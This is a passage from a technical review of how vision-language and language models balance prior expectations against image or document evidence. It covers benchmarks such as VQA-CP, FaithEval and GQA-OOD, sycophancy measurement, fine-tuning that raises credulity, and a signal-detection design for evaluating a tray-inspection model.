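One way around this is to ask the model. In *BASIL* (2025), Atwell, Heydari and colleagues ask for a model's prior, the probability of the evidence if a claim is true and if it is false, and finally the posterior. They then compare the stated posterior with the one that the model's other numbers imply. For example, if a model gives a claim a prior of 60%, and says the evidence has a 50% chance of appearing if the claim is true and 20% if it is false, the posterior should be

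(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 79%

A model that answers 90% has moved too far to be consistent with its other answers. Atwell and colleagues use this method to study sycophancy. They check whether a model changes its probability more when the user holds an opinion than when someone else does. The method works for moral and cultural questions with no agreed answer, but a model can pass the test with numbers that are all wrong, as long as they are consistent with each other.

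### The right direction and the right amount

A good system relies more on its prior when the evidence is worse, as in precision weighting and much of human perception. But a system can do this and still give the evidence far too much or too little weight.

Suppose that 90% of the strawberries in a set of pictures are red and 10% are blue. A developer measures how well a model recognises the two colours in pictures of plastic cups, which are equally likely to be red or blue. The model is right 99% of the time with sharp pictures, 80% with mild blur and 60% with heavy blur. If it recognises the colours of strawberries equally well, a reading of "blue" has likelihood ratios of 99, 4 and 1.5 in favour of blue at those three levels of blur.

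The table gives the probability that a strawberry is blue after such a reading. The middle row is correct. The other rows multiply the logarithm of the likelihood ratio by 0.5 or by 2.

| Weight on the evidence | Sharp | Mild blur | Heavy blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 53% | 18% | 12% |
| 1 | 92% | 31% | 14% |
| 2 | 99.9% | 64% | 20% |

All three rows fall towards the prior of 10% as the blur increases, so a test that checks only the direction of change would pass them all. Yet with mild blur, a model with a weight of 2 would answer "blue" when red is more than twice as likely. With a sharp picture, a model with a weight of 0.5 would be almost undecided when it should be 92% sure.

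Determining which row is right requires measuring the model's actual accuracy at each level of blur. The weights that Barua and colleagues report cannot replace this measurement, because they compare each source with the model's own response to that source alone. If a model is nearly certain of its readings of blurred pictures but only 80% of them are right, a weight of 1 would carry that overconfidence into the combined answer.

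Barua and colleagues could not make the comparison, because neither the passage nor the image in their questions was the correct source. Vankadaru and DuTell did not make it either. The image was right in all their main conflict cases, so a model that always trusted the image would have scored perfectly. Testing whether a model gives images the right weight also requires ordinary images, in realistic proportions, to measure how often the model misreads them as unusual.

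The comparison is easier with text because researchers can specify every probability. Filbry and colleagues compared models with the correct posterior in their protein test, and Shao and colleagues did the same with reports that might be copies of one another. Laubrock checked the size of the models' response to a stated base rate, but not whether they gave the texts themselves the right weight. The closest example with images is Kawakatsu and Ishiyama's study of false sums, in which they judged each model's corrections against its measured rate of misreading digits.

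## How training and testing against priors can produce overconfidence in evidence

Suppose every picture in a test has been altered so that the usual answer is wrong, and each question has four options. A guesser who never sees the pictures and always gives the usual answer scores zero. One who rules out the usual answer and guesses among the other three scores 33% on average. If every altered dog has five legs, a guesser who adds one to the usual number of legs scores 100% on the dog questions. A model trained on such pictures can therefore improve its score by learning to distrust the expected answer, without perceiving any better. A developer who keeps whichever method scores highest can select for the same distrust.

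A more careful learner can also become overconfident. Suppose a model trains on dog photographs, half of them altered to show five legs, and learns that proportion exactly. As in the earlier table, a reading of "five" with a likelihood ratio of 950 will make it 99.9% sure that a photograph shows five legs. For ordinary photographs, of which one in 100,000 shows five legs, it should be only 0.9% sure. The model judges the strength of its evidence correctly, but it would be badly overconfident in use because it has learned the wrong base rate.

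A developer who knows both proportions could correct the model's odds by dividing them by 100,000. But this works only if the model reports different probabilities for odds of 950 to 1 and odds of 100,000 to 1, rather than reporting both as 100%.

### VQA-CP and the guesser that never saw an image

The clearest case is VQA-CP, a benchmark that predates today's VLMs. Visual question answering (VQA) models of the time picked from a fixed list of a thousand or more answers, and they could often guess the right one from the question alone. For example, most questions beginning "Is there a" had the answer "yes".

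VQA-CP, short for "changing priors", was meant to penalise such guessing. It is a new split of an existing dataset, VQA v2, whose questions were sorted into 65 types by their first few words. Questions with the same type and answer were grouped together, and each group was assigned at random to the training set or the test set. If the "yes" answers for one type went into training and the "no" answers into the test, a model that had only learned to answer "yes" would fail.

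In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) noticed that this made the answer frequencies in the test set roughly the inverse of those in training. They built a guesser that used only the question type, ignoring the image and the rest of the question. It counted the training answers for each type and guessed in inverse proportion. If 90 training answers for a type were "yes" and 10 were "no", it would say "no" 90% of the time.

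This guesser scored 83% on yes/no questions, while the best published method in the comparison scored 73%. It also scored higher on questions about numbers, at 49% against 31%. It got almost nothing right on the remaining questions, which have too many possible answers to guess.

They also took an ordinary trained model and blocked its top-ranked answer, so it gave its second choice instead. Accuracy on yes/no questions rose from 43% to 82%. But overall accuracy fell from 65% to 31% on 8,000 questions they had held back from the training set, where answers followed the usual pattern.

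(Swapping "yes" and "no" in a model that is right 43% of the time should give only about 57%. The rest of the rise probably comes from how the researchers picked the version of each model to report. Following common practice, which they criticise, they used the point in training with the best test score, and this point could differ between the two methods.)

| Method | Ordinary questions | VQA-CP test, yes/no | VQA-CP test, all | VQA v2, after retraining |
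|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess by training frequency | 37.6% | 25.9% | 10.4% | 32.0% |
| Guess by inverted frequency | 24.4% | 83.3% | 31.8% | 27.5% |
| Trained model | 64.7% | 43.0% | 38.8% | 59.9% |
| Trained model, top answer blocked | 30.9% | 82.4% | 40.6% | 31.8% |
| Trained model, penalty weight 5 | 59.3% | 75.1% | 51.2% | 59.2% |
| Trained model, penalty weight 12 | 54.2% | 83.9% | 55.4% | 57.2% |

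The last two rows use a regulariser, an extra penalty during training, which resembles the methods that other researchers had published. Teney and colleagues paired each question with a random image from another question and penalised the model for giving the correct answer a high probability there. The model then minimised

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × penalty

where λ is the weight of the penalty. The idea is that a model has no business being confident in an answer when the image is irrelevant. But with an irrelevant image, the best available answer is the one that is usually true, so the penalty discourages sound reasoning.

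Raising λ trades one score for the other. At a weight of 12, the model beat every published method in the comparison on the test as a whole, with 55.4% against 52.0%, but lost 10.5 points on ordinary questions. If a share x of the questions in actual use resembled the test and the rest were ordinary, the penalty would raise overall accuracy only when

16.6x > 10.5(1 − x)

or when x is above about 39%. At a weight of 5, the threshold is about 31%. For blocking the top answer, it is 95%.

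Most researchers had missed this loss because they trained one copy of the model on VQA-CP for the difficult test, but measured ordinary accuracy on a second copy trained on VQA v2. VQA v2 pairs each question with two images that have different answers, so "yes" and "no" are about equally common. The penalty does little harm there because there is little imbalance to invert. At a weight of 12, the apparent loss was 2.7 points instead of 10.5.

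The penalty may have brought some real benefit. On the open questions, where guessing hardly helps, a penalty weight of 5 raised test accuracy by 2.0 points but cut ordinary accuracy by 2.3. Teney and colleagues think some settings improve generalisation, but the improvement doesn't show in the overall score because yes/no and number questions dominate it.

A similar problem turned up later with VLMs. Contrastive decoding is meant to weaken a model's prior by subtracting its output for a distorted image from its output for the real one. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) examined its results on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether an object is in a picture. On one set of pictures, one such method raised accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6% and the share of "yes" answers from 39.2% to 46.4%. On another set, where the model already said "yes" 54.0% of the time, the method raised that share to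 63.3% and lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%. It had moved the model's criterion towards "yes", which helps only when the model says "yes" too rarely. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) adds that when a model wrongly says an object is present, the method sometimes pushes the answer even further towards "yes".

### Tests that reward answering from a false document

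Deliberately false documents are the text equivalent of altered images. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) includes about 1,000 questions with such documents among its 4,900. These are multiple-choice school science questions for which a language model wrote several paragraphs of invented evidence supporting a wrong answer. For a question about why a tree branch floats on water, the document describes the magnetic properties of wood, and the benchmark scores "wood is magnetic" as correct.

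Without documents, GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the original questions correctly. With the false documents, it gave the answer they supported only 47.5% of the time, while people did so on 95% of a sample of questions.

The prompt told the models to answer "using only the information provided in the context". Under that instruction, answering "wood is buoyant" is a mistake, even though it is true. A lawyer asking about a contract needs its actual terms, and a historian asking about the advice in an old medical book needs that advice as printed. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports that more capable models are worse at reproducing a source accurately when it contains false or harmful claims. They silently change the claims, and the study traces this to post-training.

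"Wood is magnetic" is the wrong answer for a user who simply wants to know why branches float. A model that believed everything it read would get full marks on these questions, but so would a model that knew the claim was false and understood the instruction. Training for a high score may therefore produce either model.

In *When Context Misleads*, Jin, Yang and Chen (2026) separated the two cases by giving models the same question and document with different instructions. Models were told either to answer strictly from the document or to give the true answer, with a warning that the document might be misleading.

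Their own method adjusts each word of the answer towards either the document or the model's memory. It begins with a 90% probability of trusting the document under the first instruction and 30% under the second. It then updates the odds by comparing how confident the model is when it uses each source alone:

odds of trusting the document = starting odds × (confidence from document / confidence from memory)

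If the document makes the model twice as confident as its memory does, the odds favouring the document over memory rise from 9:1 to 18:1 under the first instruction, and from 3:7 to 6:7 under the second, which still slightly favours memory. Compared with ordinary RAG, the full method improved factual accuracy by up to 65.4 points when the documents were false, and kept or improved the models' ability to follow a document on request. However, the 30% is fixed, and would be too low for a collection whose documents are nearly always right.

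### Training models to follow their context

Some developers train models to rely more on documents. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) adds training examples in which the model's own knowledge is wrong and the document supplies the expected answer. This is sensible because fine-tuning on facts a model already knows can teach it to ignore its documents. But if the document supplies the right answer in every example, the model never learns when to reject one. AdaCAD, which requires no training, carries a similar risk because it exaggerates a document's effect most when the document conflicts with the model's own knowledge.

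The most direct evidence of harm comes from Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in a different paper also called *When Context Misleads*. They gave models false rules with several worked examples. In one case, a user claims that the real net force on an object is its mass times its final velocity, divided by the time taken, and gives three calculations that follow this rule. The user then asks for the actual force on a 4 kg object that speeds up from 12 to 18 m/s in 3 seconds. The correct answer is 8 newtons, but the false rule gives 24.

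They then fine-tuned four models with two existing methods that train models to learn from examples in a prompt. MetaICL trains a model on many tasks presented as worked examples. Symbol Tuning replaces meaningful labels with arbitrary symbols, so the model has to rely on the examples. Neither method teaches a model to check whether the examples are true. The table shows the share of answers that fit the true rule, out of all answers that fit either the true or the false rule.

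| Model | Before | MetaICL | Symbol Tuning | J-ICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 27.7% | 22.9% | 26.4% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.5% | 24.3% | 9.8% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 24.1% | 22.3% | 8.3% | 36.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 4.3% | 20.3% | 43.3% |

Both methods made every model more likely to follow the false rule, though sometimes only slightly. Both also made every model better at ordinary tasks with valid examples, so a developer who measured only those tasks would have seen every model improve.

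The last column shows the paper's own method, J-ICL, which trains models on pairs of prompts, one where the demonstrated rule applies to the question and one where it doesn't. This improved ordinary learning from examples in all four models and resistance to false rules in three of them. Leaving the inapplicable rules out of Qwen3-8B's training lowered its score from 34.0% to 17.3%.

A model might pass by learning that words such as "private" signal a false rule. Li and colleagues checked for this by describing the same rule as either private or official, while stating that it applied. Qwen3-8B's answer stayed the same in about 97% of cases, so it probably wasn't relying on that shortcut. After J-ICL, all four models still followed the false rule more often than the true one.

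Models can be this credulous without special training. Among the commercial models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.1% and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 13.6%. Training models to use context may make this existing weakness worse.

*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) tested 39 models on whether they answer when the context contains enough information and abstain when it doesn't. Most answered too often. Training on more answerable questions made this worse, while training on more unanswerable ones made the models abstain too often. When the two kinds of question came from different datasets, models could learn to recognise the dataset instead of checking the context.

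*FaithfulRAG* (2025) reports that one existing method for making models follow documents reduced one main type of error by 8.6% on average, but increased misreadings of the documents by up to 12.8%. The paper's own method reduced that error by 6.8% and misreadings by 1.6%.

Training a model to follow documents sometimes seems to do little harm to its other abilities. *SI-FACT* (2025) improved faithfulness to documents with only 1,000 training examples that the model generated itself, and found a minor loss on four tests of general ability. But a model could keep its general ability and still lose its resistance to false documents.

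According to *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), fine-tuning of any kind can make a model less factual and less well calibrated, especially on narrow subjects or new facts. A researcher therefore can't attribute such a decline to counterfactual data without comparing the model to one given the same amount of fine-tuning on ordinary data.

### Training on altered and unusual images

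For images, the method used to weaken a model's priors matters at least as much as the goal. Ma and colleagues compared three methods on one open model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Post-hoc penalises answers that the model would also give for an empty image. NaPO trains the model to prefer answers that fit the image over answers that fit the prior. MAPS, their own method, finds the model's strongest priors and fine-tunes it on sentences about real exceptions to them.

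| Measure | Before | Post-hoc | NaPO | MAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on images that conflict with the prior | 51.3% | 61.9% | 57.3% | 59.0% |
| Questions answered "correctly" without the image | 147 | 385 | 209 | 154 |
| MMMU-Pro (reasoning about images) | 55.9% | 41.9% | 49.5% | 56.8% |
| MMStar (general vision) | 70.9% | 56.2% | 66.5% | 69.3% |
| RealWorldQA (everyday photographs) | 71.5% | 53.1% | 66.0% | 71.7% |

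Post-hoc did best on the conflicts and worst on everything else, losing 14 to 18 points on the three ordinary benchmarks in the table. The second row helps explain why. The 4,500 questions in the conflict benchmark have unusual correct answers by design, so a model with sound priors should rarely give those answers without the image. After Post-hoc, the model did so more than twice as often as before, which means that part of its apparent improvement in using the image came from damage to its prior.

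MAPS gained almost as much with little loss in ordinary performance. In six other models, no score on an ordinary benchmark changed by more than 0.9 points. MAPS trains on text alone, so it probably doesn't improve the model's vision. It correctly teaches the model that exceptions exist, instead of penalizing it for knowing what is normal. The choice of which expectations to train on also matters. When the researchers extended the training to expectations that the model held with only 50% confidence, instead of 90%, its MMMU-Pro score fell to 50.9% and its MMStar score to 63.8%.

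*Beyond Perception Errors* (Alam, 2026) found that training a model on one rule can damage its performance on the opposite rule. Models were shown finished games, such as noughts and crosses, and asked who had won. Three in a row wins under the standard rule and loses under the inverse rule. Training on either rule alone improved accuracy under that rule but lowered it under the other. Training on both rules in two games improved performance under both in two new games.

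In a second experiment, Alam trained two small Qwen models to count the legs of simple computer-drawn animals. Before training, neither model got any of the altered animals in VLMBias right. Afterwards, they scored between 22% and 35% on them, depending on the model and the training method. Their accuracy on ordinary animals stayed nearly perfect, so they hadn't just learned to avoid the usual number. They did not reliably improve on logos, flags and other objects.

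Alam notes that the training could slightly reduce ordinary accuracy, and even a small loss matters when altered animals are rare. A model that gained 35 points on altered animals and lost one point on normal ones would be more accurate overall only if more than about 3% of the animals were altered.

Other studies also report gains. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *CF-VLM*, fine-tuned VLMs on matched factual and counterfactual examples, with a separate training objective to preserve the ordinary link between images and text. The models did better on general benchmarks and on small edits. *CFPO* (2026) used reinforcement learning to reduce reliance on language priors and reports improvements on a range of benchmarks. Worked examples in a prompt can also help without training, and *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* found that they barely reduced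 average performance on ordinary images.

There is little direct evidence that such training leaves models lastingly overconfident in what they see or read. On VQA-CP, a method can score well by discounting the usual answer, but those results come from older models that chose from a fixed list of answers. Li and colleagues show that training can make models more credulous, but they did not measure confidence. Laubrock's study of AI-written text shows that a model can learn to rely on a cue that misleads it elsewhere, which is a related problem.

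The most suggestive figures on confidence come from Ma and colleagues, who measured how far adding the image moved the model's log-odds towards the correct answer. MAPS raised the average shift from 10.6 to 18.8. The extra 8.2 multiplies the odds by about 3,600, yet accuracy on the conflicts rose by less than 8 points. The researchers count a larger shift as an improvement, but it might instead be a sign of overconfidence. This measure can't settle which, because the shift also grows if the model starts out more doubtful of the unusual answer, and every image in the test shows something unusual. Checking calibration would require comparing the model's probabilities with how often it was right, on ordinary images as well.

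### Signs of overcorrection

An overcorrected model reports anomalies in normal inputs. These errors can be rare enough to escape notice and still be harmful. If a model wrongly reports an extra leg in 1% of normal photographs, its accuracy on them falls by only one percentage point. But if one photograph in 100,000 really shows a five-legged dog, the model will raise about 1,000 false alarms for every real case.

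A prompt alone can produce this error. In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025), researchers told models that a medical image probably showed unusual anatomy, named the supposed abnormality, and asked for a different answer only if the image clearly supported one. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 44% to 95% on unusual images but fell from 80% to 42% on normal ones. The prompt contained the correct answer for unusual images, so the rise isn't evidence of better vision. On normal images, GPT-5 often accepted the wrong answer the prompt suggested.

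A milder warning also reduced accuracy. Ming and colleagues told models to answer "conflict" if their documents disagreed. On ordinary documents with no disagreement, the instruction cut Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 90% to 85% and GPT-4o's from 85% to 83%.

Another sign is confidence that stays high as the input gets worse. As a picture of a dog becomes more blurred, a model asked how many legs it has should move back towards "four", and with a blank picture it should be about as sure of "four" as with no picture. If it remains 95% sure of "five" under heavy blur, it is overrating its evidence or has learned to expect altered dogs. On a test with only five-legged dogs, the model would score well and seem robust to blur, so the fault shows up only when some of the blurred dogs have four legs.

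A model that trusts documents too much will adopt planted errors even when the user has asked for the truth. *ClashEval* measured this as context bias, which is how often a false document changes an answer that the model gets right by itself. If fine-tuning raises both this rate and the model's score on *FaithEval*, the model has become more gullible, even if it has also become better at following instructions. The test documents should include errors that people actually believe, like the misconceptions in the test by Chen and colleagues, who point out that relying more on the context is the wrong response when the context is false.

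## Designing an evaluation that rewards the right balance

To detect overcorrection, a test needs many cases in which the usual answer is right, and its scores have to reflect how common those cases are in use. For example, a factory might pack kits of twelve surgical instruments and use a VLM to check a photograph of each open tray. About 1 tray in 100 lacks an instrument. The model's prior should favor twelve instruments, but the model should answer eleven when a photograph clearly shows eleven.

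### The design in seven steps

1. State the task and the deployment distribution. The question is whether this tray lacks an instrument, not how many instruments such kits usually contain. The factory should write down how often trays are incomplete, which instruments go missing, how good the photographs are and what each kind of mistake costs. The base rate has to come from the trays that the model will actually check.

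2. Pair each altered item with its ordinary twin. The tester photographs the same tray twice, once complete and once without the scissors. If software removes the scissors, the picture of the complete tray should go through the same software, so that traces of editing don't reveal the answer. In a test of whether models know when to act, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, extended the pair to a set of four. They combined a humidifier and an industrial dehumidifier with a very dry room and a dangerously wet one, and asked whether using the device was wise. A model that always approves of humidifiers gets half of the humidifier questions wrong.

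3. Vary the quality of the evidence from clear to useless. Each pair should appear at several levels of blur or glare, ending with a blank picture. The blur has to survive any shrinking that the model applies to its input.

4. Include misleading evidence. In some complete trays, one instrument should lie hidden under another. In some incomplete ones, a packing slip should say that all twelve are there. For documents, the four versions of each question that Pham and Tran used are a good template.

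5. Tell the model the base rate in some conditions. The tester can ask each question with no stated rate, with a rate of 1% and with a rate of 50%, and score each condition for the rate it states. In the study of AI-written text by Laubrock, merely adding a sentence about the base rate changed how readily models answered "AI", and so did reversing the order of the two options. The fairest comparison is therefore between two stated rates in otherwise identical prompts, averaged over both orders.

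6. Allow abstention. The prompt should say what it costs to send a tray to a person, so that the model can abstain when answering would cost more on average. The results should show abstentions separately for complete and incomplete trays.

7. Ask for probabilities. The answer "complete" could mean that the model is 51% sure or 99.9% sure, and the factory might want to recheck the tray in one case but not the other.

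### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which Birnbaum applied to the taxicab witness, separates how well a model distinguishes the two kinds of tray from how readily it reports a problem. Let H be the hit rate, the share of incomplete trays that the model reports as incomplete. Let F be the false alarm rate, the share of complete trays that it wrongly reports. Then sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c) are

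d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.933) is 1.5 and z(0.067) is −1.5. A model that reports 93.3% of the incomplete trays and 6.7% of the complete ones has a d′ of 3 and a c of 0. A positive c means the model needs stronger evidence before it reports a problem, and a negative c means weaker evidence is enough.

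A d′ of zero means that the model cannot tell the trays apart, but d′ can also be negative. In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked 18 VLMs whether two photographs showed the same animal. The hardest set contained pairs of different animals that looked alike and pairs of photographs in which the same animal looked different. On this set, d′ was below zero for 17 of the models, which shows that they were judging by general resemblance instead of individual markings.

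If H or F is exactly 0% or 100%, z is infinite. The usual correction is to add 0.5 to the number of reports and 1 to the number of items before calculating each rate. If a model gives nearly every item the same answer, its probabilities are more informative than its answers. Laubrock used

d′ = √2 × z(AUC)

where AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen anomaly a higher probability of being one than it gives a randomly chosen ordinary item. This doesn't depend on where the model sets its criterion.

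Two models can have nearly the same accuracy and need opposite corrections. Dong and colleagues give an example from When2Call, a benchmark that tests how well a model decides when to use a tool. Averaged over cases that needed the tool and cases that didn't, gemma-2-9b scored 65% and Phi-3.5-mini 64%. But gemma-2-9b rarely used the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini used it on most questions, including many that didn't need it.

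Dong and colleagues also found that a model can seem cautious because it prefers to answer "no". They reversed some of their questions, for instance by asking whether using the tool would be a mistake. Of the 16 models tested this way, four had seemed cautious mainly for this reason, while the other twelve really were cautious. In the factory's test, half of the prompts could therefore ask whether the tray is complete and half whether something is missing.

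### Why the best judge may miss half the anomalies

If the evidence for ordinary and anomalous cases follows two normal curves with equal spread, Bayes' rule gives the best criterion. Let p be the share of anomalies and let x be the strength of the evidence, measured from the midpoint between the two curves. The log-odds of an anomaly are then

ln[p / (1 − p)] + d′x

The two answers are equally probable when this sum is zero, so if both kinds of error cost the same, the best criterion is

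c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

For the factory, suppose d′ is 3 and p is 1%. The best criterion is ln(99) / 3, or about 1.53. A judge who uses it reports only 49% of the incomplete trays and 0.12% of the complete ones. A neutral judge with the same eyesight but a criterion of 0 reports 93% of the incomplete trays but also 6.7% of the complete ones. The table shows the results each judge would get on 10,000 trays, of which 100 are incomplete.

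| Judge | Incomplete trays caught | False alarms | Total errors | Cost if a miss is 100 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for equal costs (c = 1.53) | 49 | 12 | 63 | about 5,100 |
| Neutral (c = 0) | 93 | 661 | 668 | about 1,300 |
| Always says "complete" | 0 | 0 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Always says "incomplete" | 100 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 9,900 |

If both kinds of error are equally bad, the judge who misses half of the anomalies does better than the neutral judge, because it is wrong in 0.6% of cases rather than 6.7%. A test made only of anomalies would wrongly rank the neutral judge higher, with 93% correct against 49%, and would rank the judge who always says "incomplete" highest. A test with equal numbers of anomalies and ordinary cases would also favour the neutral judge, by 93% to 74%.

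The last column of the table reverses the ranking. If a surgeon might discover the missing scissors during an operation, a miss could easily be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary recheck. When a miss costs k times as much as a false alarm, the best criterion is

c = ln[(1 − p) / (kp)] / d′

With k = 100 and p = 1%, this is almost exactly zero, so the neutral judge is about right. The neutral judge is better than the other one once a miss is about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. Unless the evaluation states how bad each error is, nobody can say which judge is better for the factory.

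These figures depend on the two curves having equal spread. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found unequal spreads in every language model it tested, so the formula may give only an approximate criterion. A developer can check the criterion by trying several thresholds on the model's probabilities and calculating the loss at each.

As with contrastive decoding, a change of criterion can be mistaken for progress. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of building damage assessment, points out that a model can raise its accuracy on a benchmark with many unsafe buildings just by calling more buildings unsafe.

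A rule that ignores the picture is also worth scoring. In the factory example, always saying "complete" leads to fewer errors than the neutral judge makes. Rayeed and colleagues included such rules in their benchmark, where one task was to measure beetles photographed beside a scale bar. A rule that gave one fixed size for each type of measurement came within 20% of the true size 41% of the time, and 15 of the 18 models did worse.

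### Reporting common and rare answers separately

GQA-OOD is an early benchmark that measures how well the same model performs on common and rare answers. Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues introduced it in *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?* (2020) and built it from GQA, an existing set of questions about photographs. They grouped questions by subject, such as the colour of roses, and kept the groups in which some answers were much more common than others. An answer counted as rare if it appeared at most 1.2 times as often as the average answer in its group. For example, in a group of 100 questions with ten different answers, any answer that appeared 12 times or fewer would be rare.

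Scoring rare answers separately showed a difference between two models that was barely visible in their overall accuracy. Kervadec and colleagues trained two models of the same design, one on balanced data and the other on data with stronger biases. The first scored 60.7% overall and the second 59.8%, but on the rarest answers they scored 24.6% and 18.3%.

They then tested three bias-reduction methods that other researchers had developed on VQA-CP, a benchmark whose test answers roughly invert the training answers.

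| Method | VQA-CP | GQA-OOD, common answers | GQA-OOD, rare answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40.1% | 49.1% | 42.1% |
| RUBi | 44.2% | 40.8% | 35.7% |
| LM | 52.0% | 35.9% | 32.2% |
| BP | 39.9% | 34.5% | 30.8% |

LM gained 12 points on VQA-CP, but on GQA-OOD it lost 13 points on common answers and 10 on rare ones. The VQA-CP score alone would not have revealed these losses. Reporting only the gap between common and rare answers would also have been misleading, because all three methods narrowed the gap by making the model worse at both.

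Kervadec and colleagues also gave a model the correct list of objects in each picture instead of the picture. The model's accuracy hardly depended on how rare the answer was. Bayes' rule predicts this, because nearly perfect evidence outweighs any ordinary prior.

GQA-OOD also has a validation set with its own rare answers, so developers can adjust their methods without using the test set. But rare answers make up 38% of the test questions, so the overall score doesn't predict performance where anomalies are 1% of cases.

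### Reweighting scores to the deployment distribution

A random sample would need about 100,000 trays to include 1,000 incomplete ones. It is much cheaper to test equal numbers of both and weight the results afterwards. The weight for each kind of item is

weight = share in actual use / share in the test

For incomplete trays this is 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02, and for complete ones it is 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98. With these weights, the accuracy of the more cautious judge rises from 74% to 99.4%, while the neutral judge stays at 93.3%. If the errors have different costs, the figure to report is

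expected cost = p × (1 − H) × cost of a miss + (1 − p) × F × cost of a false alarm

*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (Godau, Kalinowski et al., 2023) recommends this measure for medical imaging. The researchers trained neural networks on 30 classification tasks, then tested them on mixes in which the most common class was up to ten times as common as the rarest. Ordinary accuracy on these mixes differed from accuracy on the balanced development set by up to 18 percentage points. Expected cost, weighted for the new mix, gave reliable predictions even when the estimated class shares were slightly wrong. A decision threshold tuned on the balanced set did not transfer to the other mixes.

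A developer who is unsure of the deployment mix can save the model's answers once and recalculate the score for several mixes. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) similarly resamples its test set to simulate many mixes, so that it tests every method on the same cases.

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. The cautious judge raises a false alarm on about 1 complete tray in 800, so a test with 1,000 complete trays would produce only one or two false alarms, and chance could easily double or halve the estimate. For a test of fixed size, using about seven complete trays for every incomplete one gives the most precise estimate of this judge's overall error rate. The tester can keep the matched pairs and add more ordinary trays. But if a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, an even split is about right for estimating how much harm the neutral judge's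 errors do.

The method assumes that H and F are the same in the test as in use. That assumption could fail if real incomplete trays look different from staged ones, or if the judge behaves differently when anomalies are common.

### What radiology shows about rare cases

Radiologists have studied the second problem for decades. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, about three or four of every 1,000 women screened in North America have breast cancer, whereas laboratory search tasks usually include a target in half or all of the images. Researchers have good reason to overrepresent rare findings, since a random sample may contain too few to study. *Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models in Detection and Position Assessment* (2026) compared AI models with radiologists on 377 chest X-rays chosen from 4,813, including all ten with a badly placed breathing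 tube. A random sample of 377 would have contained fewer than one of those ten on average.

However, enrichment can change how people read the images. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months. This raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to only about 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported noticing. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, knowing it was a study.

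| Setting | Cancers missed | False positives | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, about 1% cancers | 30% | 20% | 1.4 | 0.16 |
| Laboratory, 50% cancers | 12% | 27% | 1.8 | −0.28 |

The last two columns are calculated from the reported error rates using the formulas above. The radiologists demanded less evidence in the laboratory. Their sensitivity also seems higher there, but with only 50 cases of each kind, the difference could be due to chance. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory. Reweighting the laboratory results to match the clinic's mix of cases would have given a predicted miss rate of 12%, less than half the true rate.

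The two settings differed in more than the share of cancers, so this study alone cannot prove that rarity caused the misses. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. Making targets rare shifted people's criterion towards "absent" by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, but had no significant effect on their sensitivity. The true shift may be smaller, because the smaller studies tended to report larger shifts and more than half of the eligible results lacked usable data. At least one study of medical images, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, found no increase in misses when targets were rare, possibly because its task was easy.

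Bayes' rule recommends a more cautious criterion when targets are rare, and Evans and colleagues note that this usually serves people well. Whether it serves patients depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm. With cancer in 0.3% of screenings, the clinic's error rates would suit someone who considers a missed cancer roughly 270 times as bad. This estimate is rough, partly because some of the test cancers had already been missed on an earlier reading. Anyone who thinks a missed cancer is worse than that should want radiologists to report more suspected cancers.

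Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was larger when people learned after each image whether they had been right. Such feedback mostly confirms that nothing was there. A model that receives each photograph in a separate conversation can't learn the mix this way, but one that keeps a record of past cases might. It could also infer the mix from worked examples, from a batch of images in one prompt or from a picture style typical of benchmarks. The test should therefore resemble actual use in these respects too.

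The surest check is the one Evans and colleagues used. The factory could slip a few trays with known defects into the normal queue and remove them before shipping. If the model catches a far smaller share of these defects than it did in the test, the test's hit rate doesn't apply to actual use.

### Scoring probabilities

Scoring a model on accuracy alone doesn't reward it for reporting honest probabilities. Suppose a model's evidence justifies 80% confidence that a tray is complete. It will be right 80% of the time whether it reports 60%, 80% or 99%, because any probability above 50% counts as the answer "complete".

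A proper scoring rule gives the best average score to a forecaster who reports the probability it actually holds. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is q and the model reports r, the average penalty is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r²

which is lowest when r equals q. The logarithmic score is −ln of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, and it has the same property. The table shows the average penalty for each report when the true probability is 80%.

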